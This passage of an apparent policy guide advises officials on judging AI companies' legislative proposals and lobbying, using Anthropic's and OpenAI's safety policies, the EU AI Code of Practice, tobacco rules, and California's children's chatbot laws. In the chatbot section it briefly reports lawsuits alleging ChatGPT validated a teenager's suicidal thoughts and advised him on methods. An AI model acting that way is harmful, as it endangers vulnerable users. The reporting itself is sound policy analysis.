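Later revisions partly reversed this change. Since April 2026, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Version 3.4, the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy doesn't require it. That is more reassuring than silence, but it doesn't commit the company to pausing in those cases.

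OpenAI made a similar move in April 2025, writing in a post on its framework that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the overall risk had changed and check that the adjustment wouldn't add much to it. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism and that the same revision ended mandatory tests of whether models could spread disinformation.

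Both companies therefore make their strictness depend on their rivals. OpenAI starts with its normal safeguards and may lower them if a rival is careless, while Anthropic now starts with modest commitments and will raise some of them if rivals are careful. OpenAI's approach protects the public better as long as nobody uses the exception, but one careless company could lead the others to invoke exceptions one after another.

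If a company really dropped a promise because of competition, it should want a law that imposes the same duty on everyone. An official can check whether the company's bill includes each duty dropped from its old policy. Williams and Freund argued in early 2026 that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning implied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since asked Congress for legal limits on the pace of development, which would address part of the problem. If a company says it dropped a duty because of its rivals but opposes imposing that duty on them, an official has good reason to doubt its explanation.

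### Does it lobby for what it says in public?

In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Time magazine published documents on OpenAI's lobbying over the European Union's AI Act. In a 2022 paper, the company had told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and that general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. The final law's approach was similar.

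The two positions can be consistent, even though they look hypocritical. Altman wanted licenses for the most powerful future systems, and GPT-3 was already old by 2023. His original request is harder to reconcile with his statement to the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

California's two main AI safety bills make companies easier to compare, because every large company had to respond to the same text. SB 1047, from 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, a transparency law with much lighter requirements.

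| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, preferring federal rules | Opposed, then asked for a stronger law in August 2026 |
| Anthropic | Declined to support the first version, then gave cautious support after amendments | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Took no prominent position, but trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill |
| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against the bill, then called the law a positive step |

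The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to opposing SB 1047 in fifteen months. It also accuses Anthropic of having "waffled" on the bill. Anthropic had asked legislators to remove most of the state's power to penalize a developer before any harm occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that "we are not certain of this". Anthropic supported the bill more than its main competitors did, but only after helping to remove some of its enforcement powers.

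OpenAI's stated preference for federal rules is reasonable, and an official can test it by looking for a federal bill about as strong as SB 1047 that the company supported. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government override state AI laws in exchange for a voluntary partnership with the companies, which would have been weaker than SB 1047. Its 2026 request for a stronger California law is evidence that it supports stricter rules and deserves some credit, though it came only after the Hugging Face hack.

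OpenAI also came first in the study of White House commitments, which covered the year it opposed SB 1047. A company can be good at publishing safety information and still resist laws that would let a state punish it.

Official records can fill in some of what public statements omit. California's committee reports on each bill list the organizations for and against it. Federal lobbying filings give the amount spent and the subjects discussed, but often not which side the lobbyist took. Neither source is enough if the company works through a trade group, as Google's case shows. An official can ask the company for every letter and proposed amendment that it or its trade groups have sent on the subject, and ask whether it disagrees with any of them.

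### Where does its political money go?

Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest one in AI is Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favor lighter regulation. According to the political news site NOTUS, its main donors in 2025 included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

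On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and most of them are unknown. By the end of June it said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The spending totals below come from Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks election filings.

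| | Leading the Future and affiliates | Public First and affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Money the group says it raised | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | More than $80 million by June 30, 2026 |
| Spending on elections in public filings | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |
| Known donors from AI companies | Brockman, the search company Perplexity | Anthropic ($20 million) |

The fundraising totals include nonprofit groups that don't have to report most of their finances. Leading the Future's super PACs alone have reported raising $80.8 million. The spending totals cover only independent spending for or against candidates, so they omit general advertising about AI policy.

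Brockman gave his own money, so the donation doesn't establish OpenAI's position. But an official who hears OpenAI ask for stronger rules should know that its president is funding opponents of such rules, and can ask the company whether it agrees with him. The official should also consider OpenAI's funding of a California coalition on children's chatbots. Meta has also set up its own super PACs for state elections.

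Anthropic's $20 million gift is only a moderately costly signal, because it was less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $30 billion the company raised from investors in the same month. The gift could also help elect legislators who prefer Anthropic's version of a safety law. It still shows that Anthropic wants some regulation, because a company that wanted none would be unlikely to fund these candidates.

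None of this money guarantees results. In June, Fortune (2026) found that AI companies had got "very little in return" across 35 elections. So an official can learn more from a company's donations about its preferences than about what Congress is likely to do.

### How much weight the record deserves

A company's motives don't determine whether its bill is good. DuPont backed useful limits on CFCs partly for profit, and an admirable company can write a bad law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits Anthropic with bold stands that hurt its own interests a lot, but thinks its leaked draft bill was not clearly better than passing nothing.

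People within a company may also disagree with each other. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which the managements of all three companies opposed. The labels "sincere" and "self-protective" are therefore rough, because the safety staff may have written a proposal they believe in and the lawyers may have added the liability shield. An official who meets only the lobbyists can ask to speak to the people who run the company's safety tests.

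Officials should not treat every change of policy as a betrayal. Rules for a new technology will contain mistakes, and a company that expects punishment for correcting them may write vague promises or keep bad ones. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests. The longer interval may well have improved the tests, but it also halved how often the company had to run them. Because Anthropic disclosed the change, outsiders can debate whether it was justified.

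A good record can also go out of date. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and within five days he was back and most of the board was gone. A law may outlast several changes of management, so the company's present leaders can't vouch for how their successors will use the discretion the law gives them.

A company's record matters most where a bill relies on the company's judgment. If a state agency sets the test, an independent evaluator runs it, and the agency can stop the model, the law can work even if the company is selfish. If the developer chooses the test and decides whether it has passed, the public is relying on the developer's good faith. In that case, even a company with an excellent record should have to accept an outside check, because the same clause will apply to competitors with worse records.

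## Seventh step: choose the terms and the company's part in drafting

An official who has answered the six questions can adopt the proposal, adopt it with changes, use it only as evidence, or reject it.

Adopting a company's text unchanged makes sense only if it improves on the baseline, somebody independent checks compliance, and no clause benefits the company without protecting anyone else. Few proposals will meet all three conditions. More often, the safety duties are worth having but come with a clause that isn't worth having, and the official should try to change that clause.

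An official who uses a proposal as evidence writes a separate bill and draws on the company's draft for definitions, cost figures and warnings about what won't work. This approach suits a draft that puts its main duties on the wrong party, because fixing that would mean rewriting most of the draft. If a proposal would leave the public worse off and its backers won't accept changes, the official should reject it and keep the existing law.

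The hardest decision is usually whether to demand changes that might kill the bill. Suppose the bill as offered would do 20 units of good compared with the baseline, and an amended version would do 60. If the bill fails whenever the amendments do, demanding them is worthwhile as long as the amended version has more than a one-in-three chance of passing, because a third of 60 is 20. Nobody can measure these units, but a rough guess is often enough. If the bill as offered is worse than the baseline, the official loses nothing by insisting on the changes, so a company's threat to withdraw its support shouldn't matter.

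### Repairs and what they cost

| Defect | Amendment | Cost of the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A federal maximum blocks stricter state laws | Turn it into a minimum | Developers face different rules in different states |
| The law has no end date | Make it expire unless the legislature renews it | Useful duties can lapse through neglect |
| Fixed rules go out of date | Let an agency update them | Companies can't plan as far ahead, and they will lobby the agency |
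| Nothing happens if the safeguard fails | Set a target, with a stricter rule that applies automatically if companies miss it | Companies may work on the measurement instead of the risk |
| Developers choose their own evaluators | Have a public body assign them | Evaluations may start later, and the public body needs staff |
| A safe harbor blocks lawsuits | Delete it | Developers may put less in writing for fear of lawsuits |

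An expiry date is most useful on the clauses that help the company. A better version of the Obernolte–Trahan draft would still end the freeze on state laws after three years, but keep the safety duties. The companies would then have to ask Congress to renew the freeze, and Congress could consider how they had behaved during those three years.

An agency that can update the rules can also loosen them under a government friendlier to the companies. The law could require the agency to publish evidence before it relaxes any duty, but some bad rules would then last longer than necessary.

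Automatic tightening needs a target that somebody outside the company can measure, such as how often independent testers get past a model's safeguards. Legislators also have to write the stricter rule years before they need it, when they know least about the technology. They could let the agency postpone the rule once, for a fixed period, if it publishes its reasons.

Legislators can delete a safe harbor and still protect careful developers. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as evidence that a company was careful, but not as conclusive proof. Legislators can write this rule into the bill. A developer that did everything the law required would then have a good defense, but an injured person could still argue that the developer knew about a danger the law didn't cover.

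If the company will accept only some of these changes, the official should usually seek changes to preemption and the liability shield first. A legislature can add an audit or a larger fine next year, but states can't fix a federal law that stops them from acting, and people injured while the shield is in force may never recover their losses.

### Keeping companies out: the tobacco treaty

A legislature must also decide who writes the text. The strictest model comes from the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

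WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) recommend that officials deal with tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public whenever possible. Under the guidelines, governments should refuse bills that the industry drafted or helped to draft, voluntary codes offered in place of a law, and youth-education programs like the ones Philip Morris ran. Tobacco company employees should not sit on bodies that set health policy. Companies should have to report their lobbying, charitable gifts and political donations, and pay a penalty if they lie. Article 5.3 is binding, but the guidelines are recommendations that countries apply as far as their own laws allow.

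Most countries follow them only in part. Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025), a review by campaigners, covered 100 countries. Scores got worse in 46 and better in 34. Only nine countries had written Article 5.3 into their tobacco laws, and 14 had a register of lobbyists. At least 20 governments were collaborating with the industry, for instance on training or operations against smuggling. Assunta and Dela Rosa (2025), in *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index*, add that in the treaty's 2025 progress report, governments themselves named industry interference as their main challenge.

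Campaigners may score governments harshly, and the index measures only how far governments keep the industry at a distance, not whether doing so reduces smoking. WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026) draws on six interviews with tobacco control advocates, who described similar industry tactics everywhere but very different effects, depending on the strength of a country's institutions. That is discouraging for a government with few staff, which may want a simple ban on industry influence but have trouble enforcing it.

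The guidelines start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between tobacco companies and public health. It's hard to say the same of AI companies, whose products have large legitimate uses. Governments could also learn about smoking from doctors and epidemiologists, whereas AI companies hold much of the information their regulators need.

A government can get information from companies without letting them help draft the rules. Even the tobacco guidelines allow the contact with the industry that regulation requires, and they encourage governments to demand data. An AI regulator with the legal power to obtain test results could question a developer's engineers for weeks and then write the rule itself.

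### Giving the drafting to independent experts: the EU's Code of Practice

The European Union let AI companies take part in drafting its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models but asked other people to write the text. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets broad duties for developers of these models and called for the code to fill in the details. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, this arrangement arose because very specific rules can be obsolete before they apply, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply.

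According to Euronews (2024), many auditors thought that companies had committed to little in the first version of the EU's disinformation code, in 2018. The European Commission then brought in civil society groups and pushed the companies to appoint an independent academic as chair. The Commission's AI Office still leaned toward drafting the AI code behind closed doors at first, and opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

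The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists their lack of financial interests among the reasons for choosing them. They ran four working groups, published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and collected comments on each. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports more than 1,000 participants. The final text came out on July 10, 2025, about two months after the AI Act's deadline.

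Companies had better access than anyone else. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, found that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs. About 350 other organizations had to submit questions through an app and vote on them, and could not unmute themselves in meetings. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that each meeting was limited to ten preselected speakers. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when organizers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

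The companies complained too. Google told the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers, and Project DISCO, a tech industry site, objected that people had only ten days to comment on the first draft. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring".

Some of the lobbying seems to have worked. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft did so. The same draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of outside datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. But the chairs may have found the companies' arguments convincing, and the US government was also pressing the Commission, so we can't tell from the sequence of drafts who caused the changes.

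The Commission also hired consultants to support the process. Corporate Europe Observatory found that one of them, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and that Google, Meta and Microsoft were paying members of another, the think tank CEPS. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarized comments, which can still influence what the chairs read. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman.

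The most serious complaint is about the last few months of drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, a policy researcher, object that a few American companies got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. These companies had leverage because some officials measured success by signatures. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that the Commission could have adopted the Code without any signatures, perhaps in a stricter form.

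Most of the leading companies signed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the big Chinese developers aren't on the list. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that refuse are still bound by the Act and have to show compliance some other way, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025).

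The final safety chapter does generally expect developers of the most advanced models to bring in independent external evaluators, with exceptions. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act relies on self-regulation more than earlier EU product laws did and leaves developers a lot of discretion. The experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) strongly disagreed that EU policy should rely mainly on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice.

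A later dispute exposed a weakness in the Commission's powers. The Act requires developers to keep information on the energy their models use, but the Code seems to excuse them from doing so in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to correct this. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission replied that it could only judge the Code as a whole. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked for a first meeting by March 2026. A legislature that copies the EU's process should let its agency amend individual clauses, or a bad clause could survive because the rest of the code is acceptable.

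Enforcement has barely begun, so it is too early to know whether the Code has made any model safer. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Just before the powers took effect, the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

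### Open lobbying with disclosure

In the United States, companies can write a bill and hand it to a legislator. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, so Congress has mostly required lobbyists to register and report instead of restricting what they do. The Congressional Research Service's *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20* traces this approach to James Madison, who wanted many competing interest groups so that none could dominate.

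Lobbying reports must name the client, the agencies contacted, the bills involved and the money spent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*. They don't have to include text the lobbyist drafted. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client over three months doesn't count as that client's lobbyist. An organization that only urges the public to contact Congress doesn't have to register, as the Congressional Research Service (2008) noted. GAO, the congressional watchdog that audits these reports, doesn't have to look for lobbyists who never registered.

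A banking bill from 2013 shows what the reports can leave out. The House voted to relax a rule that kept banks from using insured deposits to trade certain risky investments. Reporters then obtained a draft by lobbyists for the bank Citigroup. NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013) reports that 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected the bank's recommendations. Representative Daniel Kildee, who had voted for the bill in committee, said nobody had told him who wrote it. He later voted against it on the House floor. A version became law in December 2014 as part of a spending bill.

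Lee Drutman, a researcher who had worked on banking policy in Congress, blamed a lack of staff. Lobbyists offered overworked offices the bill's text, talking points and help finding co-sponsors.

### Choosing a model when technical staff are scarce

Excluding the company from drafting protects officials who might not notice a slanted clause. But if those officials have no other source of expertise, they may write a rule that is impossible to follow or easy to evade. Open lobbying brings in a lot of expertise quickly and costs the government almost nothing, but an office without engineers can't tell which parts of a company's draft are technically necessary and which are there to benefit the company.

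Structured participation fits this situation best because the independent chairs supply knowledge the government lacks, and rival companies and critics can challenge one another's claims. But it takes a lot of staff. The Commission needed outside consultants to run its process, and small organizations often had only one or two people to follow it.

A state legislature can't organize 1,000 participants, but it can copy the most useful parts of the EU's process. It could pay three or four independent experts to write the technical sections and invite companies to comment in writing. Everyone should see each draft at the same time and have at least a month to respond. This matters most in the last round, when the EU gave a few companies the text first. If companies need to discuss trade secrets or security flaws in private, the experts can publish a summary of the discussion.

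The legislature also needs to be able to finish the rules without the companies. If the rules apply only to companies that agree to them, each company can demand weaker rules in exchange for signing. A bill can avoid this by setting a default rule that takes effect on a set date unless the experts have produced a better one.

### What a company should disclose

A legislature that accepts a company's draft should ask for three disclosures before the first committee vote. One is a copy of the bill marked to show which passages came from the company, its lawyers or its trade associations. With such a copy, Kildee would have known about Citigroup's part in the drafting before he voted.

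The company should also list the groups it funds that have taken a position on the bill and how much it gives each one. A group can sincerely hold a position that its funder shares, so the official should check what share of the group's budget comes from the company. Transparency International EU's *Lobby transparency in the EU* (2026) goes further and calls for an enforceable ban on lying about whose interests an organization represents.

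The third disclosure is the company's own estimate of what each major clause would cost or save it, including launch delays and avoided lawsuits. A cost near zero suggests that the company already does what the clause requires. If one clause would save the company a lot, the official can look there for its main interest. The company could skew these figures, but the official can compare them with what it tells investors, and a law could punish false answers, as the tobacco guidelines recommend. The company could give sensitive figures to the legislature's budget office in confidence.

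Forcing a company to reveal its internal estimates would go well beyond current American lobbying law and might raise constitutional objections. A committee could avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing to work from a company's draft only if the company discloses its estimates. A company that refused could still testify and send letters like anyone else.

### Rejecting a good rule because a company wants it

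Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, told NPR that it doesn't matter whether a bill's language comes from a lobbyist or "the back of a cereal box", because the legislator who proposes it has to defend it. He had an interest in saying so, but he is right that the same words have the same legal effect whoever wrote them. Knowing who wrote a bill still helps busy people decide which bills to read more carefully. Kildee said that his colleagues might have taken "a closer look" if they had known who wrote the bill.

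Suspicion can also lead officials to reject useful rules. If they rejected everything a large AI company supported, a company could block a bill by endorsing it. Under that policy, Anthropic's endorsement would have defeated California's SB 53. Even the tobacco guidelines, applied strictly, might have led a legislator to reject the 2009 tobacco law because of Altria's early involvement in it.

An official can guard against both mistakes by having one person assess the bill without knowing who wrote it, and a second person, who does know, look for clauses that favor the author. If the first reader supports the bill and the second finds nothing that needs removing, the company's support is no reason to vote against it.

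## Worked example: OpenAI and the California rules on children's chatbots

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a California bill on chatbots for children. The company then filed a ballot measure, merged it with a child safety group's measure, and funded a coalition, some of whose participants didn't know where the money came from. In 2026 OpenAI urged the governor to sign another bill on the subject.

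### From a veto to a law

The 2025 bill, AB 1064, covered companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a human relationship with a user. The category can include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The bill would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if it was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit conversations or doing certain other harmful things. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for families, sponsored the bill.

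Tech trade groups argued that a general-purpose chatbot could comply with the bill only by shutting out everyone under 18, according to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists also opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025, because he thought it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

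Newsday reports that Newsom had signed a narrower bill, SB 243, hours before the veto. It requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and, every three hours, to remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. According to Tech Policy Press, Common Sense Media and other groups had withdrawn their support for SB 243 because they thought negotiators had weakened it.

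On October 22, Common Sense Media then filed a ballot measure that would have banned some companion chatbots for children and, according to the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), allowed new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm to children. On December 5, Thomas Hiltachk, a lawyer for OpenAI, filed a competing measure, the *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (2025), which mostly restated SB 243. CalMatters reports that under both texts, the measure with more votes would have canceled the other. OpenAI's measure would have changed little if it had passed alone, so its main effect would have been to defeat the stricter one.

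The two sides announced a merger on January 9, 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) claimed to have written the merged text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. But OpenAI's law firm had filed it the day before the announcement, as an amendment to OpenAI's own measure. A marked copy showing who wrote each passage would have been useful.

Groups that had worked with Common Sense Media on earlier bills opposed the measure. Eight of their leaders sent legislators a list of objections on February 4. On March 18 a broader coalition wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed, quotes the letter: "A company with this record does not get to write the rules." By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. In the best-known case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT validated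 his suicidal thoughts and advised him on methods.

Legislators announced SB 1119 and a matching Assembly bill in late March, according to Bay City News' *Bay Area Legislators Introduce Bill to Protect Children From AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had halted the ballot campaign by July 1. The deadline to qualify for the November ballot was June 25.

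OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom dated August 28, and the legislature passed the bill three days later. Newsom signed it on September 10 with twelve other bills on children's online safety, including limits on "addictive" social media features (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The chatbot law is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Most of its duties take effect on July 1, 2027.

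### The coalition and its money

OpenAI openly supported the ballot measure and promoted it on a call with reporters. The complaints were about the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child safety groups to back the same policies. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to advance the Act. The article adds that OpenAI reportedly provided all of the coalition's funding, and that the coalition didn't mention this in its outreach or public materials.

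Several participants were "blindsided" when they found out, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling". Futurism's *Open Secrets* calls the coalition a front group founded by lawyers working for OpenAI. Both articles rely on the same San Francisco Standard investigation, so they don't confirm each other.

The groups didn't know OpenAI was funding the campaign, so they couldn't weigh its interest before signing. A legislator who saw their names on a letter would have taken them for independent supporters. A list of the groups OpenAI was funding would have solved both problems. Nobody has shown that the groups would have refused to help if they had known, and some may have liked the policy regardless of who paid for the campaign.

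### The three texts

The table compares OpenAI's first measure with the merged measure (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, 2026) and the final law (as reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

| | OpenAI's measure, December 2025 | Merged measure, January 2026 | SB 1119, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | None | The company estimates age or uses another source, such as an app store's signal | The company relies mainly on the device's or app store's signal, or treats everyone as a child |
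| Harms to assess | None | Significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm, serious privacy intrusions, illegal discrimination |
| Design limits | Reminders every three hours, measures against sexual images | Measures against emotional dependence and some romantic role-play, time limits if parents set them | One hour per session and two per day unless a parent changes this, measures against romance and excessive flattery |
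| Audits | None | Every year, with the full report going to the attorney general | Every two years, the first by 2029, with a summary going to the attorney general |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits by injured people | Attorney general only for the new duties, up to $1,000 per violation or $10,000 if willful | Attorney general and local prosecutors, up to $5,000 per affected child or $15,000 if intentional |
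| Families' right to sue | For any violation that injures them, at least $1,000 each | Only for violations of SB 243's duties | For actual harm from violations of the main safety duties |
| Later amendments | Two-thirds of each house | Two-thirds of each house | Ordinary majority |

SB 1119 is stronger than the merged measure on most of these points, but not on audits. The merged measure required auditors to check the chatbot's answers using test accounts. Under SB 1119, they mainly check whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and they document the testing behind its safeguards. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

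The merged measure was also stricter about warning parents. If a child's account was linked to a parent's and showed a "material risk" of severe harm, the company had to alert the parent unless it had reason to think this would be bad for the child. Under SB 1119, the company must act when there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, but it can choose between alerting the parent and giving the child quick access to a crisis line. Once the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must try to tell a parent in any case.

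### Six questions about the merged measure

In January 2026 the baseline was SB 243, ordinary injury law and the governor's promise of another bill. The merged measure would have left SB 243 and injury law largely intact and added age estimation, risk assessments, audits, parental controls and a ban on advertising targeted at children. This would have been a large improvement on existing law. But the measure could have obstructed the promised bill, because it would have allowed legislators to make only amendments that are "consistent with and further the purposes" of the measure.

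The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes probably mattered more than the two-thirds vote, which drew more criticism. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0, so its supporters could easily have met a two-thirds requirement there. A company could still have challenged an amendment in court for not furthering the measure's purposes. The California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) labels the measure an ordinary statute, although State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243 and SB 1119, had objected that it would amend the state constitution.

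OpenAI stood to gain in several ways. The merger removed a harsher competing measure, and the text prevented families from suing over the new duties while families were already suing the company. OpenAI had also announced many of the required features in September 2025, including linked parent accounts, controls over memory and alerts when a teenager is in acute distress. The measure had no exemption for small companies, so a startup would have needed a yearly audit too. OpenAI's alliance with Common Sense Media fits the pattern Yandle described, in which a group with a moral cause lends credibility to a rule that benefits a business. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media's credibility would help build the trust needed for a "societal license to be able to operate".

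The measure did act on the source of the harm by requiring the company to change how its chatbot talked to children and to apply protective settings when it couldn't determine a user's age. However, time limits and memory controls worked only if a parent used them. Common Sense Media announced that the measure would stop chatbots from "simulating romantic relationships" with children, but the text covered romantic role-play only if it involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real-world relationships. Other romantic role-play, such as a chatbot playing a twelve-year-old's boyfriend, might still have been allowed.

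The audits were well designed compared with earlier industry regimes. The auditors would have tested the product, whereas Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems. But the measure set no target for reducing harm. Researchers would also have received mostly anonymized or combined data, so they might have had trouble finding out whether any particular company's chatbot had become safer.

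The attorney general would have written the rules on auditors' independence and could have asked a court to order a company to comply. The company would have paid the auditor, and apart from the conflict-of-interest rules, nothing in the text stopped it from choosing a lenient one. The state expected enforcement to cost millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, so officials apparently thought the duties were substantive.

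The fines are harder to assess because the text didn't define a "violation". Suppose a company failed to install a required safeguard and 100,000 children used the chatbot without it. A court could have fined the company $1,000 if it counted one violation, or $100 million if it counted one for each child. SB 1119 sets the penalty per affected child, so the maximum for a single negligent violation in this example would be $500 million.

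OpenAI's record was mixed. It had built parental controls before any law required them, though only after Adam Raine's parents sued. It had opposed AB 1064 and then filed a measure that could have canceled a stricter one. But it dropped its measure and accepted outside audits. This record is weak evidence of good faith and fairly strong evidence that the company responds to pressure.

### What critics and defenders saw

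In their February letter, the critics (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) objected most strongly to the definition of "severe harm". Under it, a chatbot that made a child severely depressed would not have caused severe harm unless the child was also physically injured. The risk assessments and the duty to reduce the risks they identified depended on this definition, but some other duties, including those on eating disorders and emotional manipulation, did not. The critics therefore exaggerated when they wrote that the definition "underpins the entire initiative".

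Bennett and colleagues also thought the measure appeared to bar class actions, in which many injured people sue together. It did not forbid them outright, but it preserved a child's right to sue under other state laws "in an individual capacity and not as a class representative", and a company's lawyers could have argued that this wording was meant to exclude class actions. Since few families can afford to fight a large company alone, an official should have asked for the clause to be deleted or rewritten.

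Other objections in the letter were weaker. It suggested that an exemption for commercial use might cover ChatGPT, but the exemption applied only to systems "used solely for commercial use by business entities". It also warned that the public would never see the audits. The full reports would have been confidential, but the text required the attorney general's office to publish a high-level summary of each one.

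Common Sense Media called the measure the strongest of its kind in the United States. The group had lost to the industry in 2025, and now OpenAI, the maker of the most popular chatbot, was accepting age checks, audits and state penalties. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, also saw the measure as a way to put pressure on the legislature. According to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*, he said that in an ideal world legislators would quickly pass something similar, which would "save us a lot of money" on a campaign.

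John Bennett, who signed the letter, thought this was poor bargaining. He told KQED, as quoted in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, that advocates usually open with something extremely strong and use it to negotiate. Common Sense Media had instead negotiated alone with OpenAI, given up the ban on chatbots capable of erotic talk with minors and the broader right to sue, and published the compromise.

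Both sides described the measure fairly accurately, but Common Sense Media compared it with SB 243, while the critics compared it with the bill they hoped to get from the legislature. The critics' comparison turned out to be more useful, because the legislature did pass a law with a broader definition of harm and a right to sue.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

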